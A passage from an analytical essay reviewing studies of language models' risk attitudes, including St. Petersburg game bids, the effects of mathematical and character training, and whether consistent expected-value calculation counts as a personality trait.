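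Long calculations can also cause missing answers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested some fine-tuned Gemma models that wrote out so much arithmetic that they reached the length limit before naming an option. Its tables mark the affected scores as unreliable. For either kind of missing answer, researchers should report the rate for each option order and how much the result would change if the missing answers had all chosen the same option.

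### Cautious bids in the St. Petersburg game

A related gamble can show that a model's low bid, which looks like caution, does not reflect a consistent attitude to risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In this game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but people typically offer only a small amount.

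At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models also gave finite bids, with a median of $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if none landed heads, which gave it an expected value of $21. They classed 26 of the 28 models as tracking that value instead of bidding cautiously.

The limited game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so anyone who prefers more money to less should bid no more for it than for the original, whatever their attitude to risk. But the reported figures imply that at least eleven models bid $10 or less for the original game and more than $10 for the limited one. They apparently calculated the expected value when it was finite and otherwise gave a number that sounded reasonable.

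The examples in the prompt may have influenced the models' bids. The models had to give a specific amount, and the prompt listed 10, 20 and 100 as examples. The median bids were $10 at a temperature of 0.7 and $20 at 0. The study also excluded models that couldn't calculate the game's expected value, which favoured models likely to bid $21. The inconsistency between the two games remains, but the same test without example amounts would better measure how cautious the models are.

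Other changes also had effects that are hard to explain by human-like caution. When models had $10,000 and could play 100 times, about half bid exactly $100 per game, enough to spend the whole sum. Telling the models to imagine being human made some response patterns more human-like, but at a temperature of 0 it left 65% of the patterns unchanged.

### What training changes

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to affect whether a model calculates expected value. Ge and colleagues compared open models that had the same starting point but different further training. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the other conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics chose much more like an expected-value maximiser. They found the same contrast in two other model families.

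Training can also change how cautious a model looks without changing how it responds to different gambles. At a temperature of 0, further training to follow instructions lowered 25 of 48 St. Petersburg bids but left 30 of 42 response patterns in the modified games unchanged.

A third study is harder to interpret. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used many kinds of utility function to try to predict six small models' choices between lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of an instruction-tuned Llama model but only 60% of those of a reasoning model based on Llama. The lower figure seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models maximise expected value, which is one of the simplest utility functions to fit, but some of the lottery pairs had equal expected values, so a model that decides by calculation would have no clear basis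 for choosing.

The move towards expected value is also recent. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to 2024 and found that larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for one. Later models mostly moved towards expected value, but Opus 5 did not, so greater capability alone doesn't determine whether a model calculates expected value or acts cautiously. Developers can also train for caution directly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, training on a written description of the desired character changed measures of risk attitude far more than the simpler methods it was compared with.

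### Whether a consistent rule is a trait

Even if a model chooses by calculating expected value, one could argue that it has a risk attitude. Risk neutrality is a risk attitude, and a person who always chose the option with the higher expected value would be risk-neutral, however they arrived at their choices. A trait doesn't have to work through feelings. If GPT-5.6 Sol reliably chooses this way, a developer can predict its choices, which is much of the reason for attributing a trait to it.

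The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda gave another reason to count rules as traits when they argued in the 1990s that personality includes stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". In their research at a summer camp, one child might be regularly aggressive when teased by other children but not when warned by adults, while another child showed the reverse. Averaging over the situations would make the two children look alike and hide each child's characteristic pattern.

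Claude Opus 5 could have such a pattern. It is close to neutral with its own tokens, more cautious with a human's, and very cautious about its own autonomy and influence. Averaging over all 21 situations obscures these differences. But on Mischel and Shoda's view the pattern must recur, and the battery contains only one scenario about autonomy and one about influence. If Opus 5 were just as cautious in ten new scenarios about its autonomy, and other models were not, that would be good evidence of a lasting disposition. That disposition might be to accept oversight, though, and have little to do with risk.

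The case against counting expected-value calculation as a trait is that it may apply only where the prompt supplies the numbers. A model that picks 10 over 9 shows that it can compare two numbers. To decide whether to run an untested program on a customer's server, it must first estimate the probability of failure and how much harm a failure would cause. Two models could follow the rule in every lottery and still behave differently on the server, because they estimate different probabilities of failure or have different default behaviors when they can't calculate.

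The rule also does little to distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 from one another if all three apply it. Models do differ in how readily they follow expected value over everything else in the prompt. Researchers could measure this difference with stories that favor the option with the lower expected value, then check whether the models rank in the same order on new stories. A stable ranking would be evidence of a trait, but that trait would be a style of decision-making rather than a risk attitude. Two models could share that style and still differ in how much risk they accept when the prompt doesn't give the odds.
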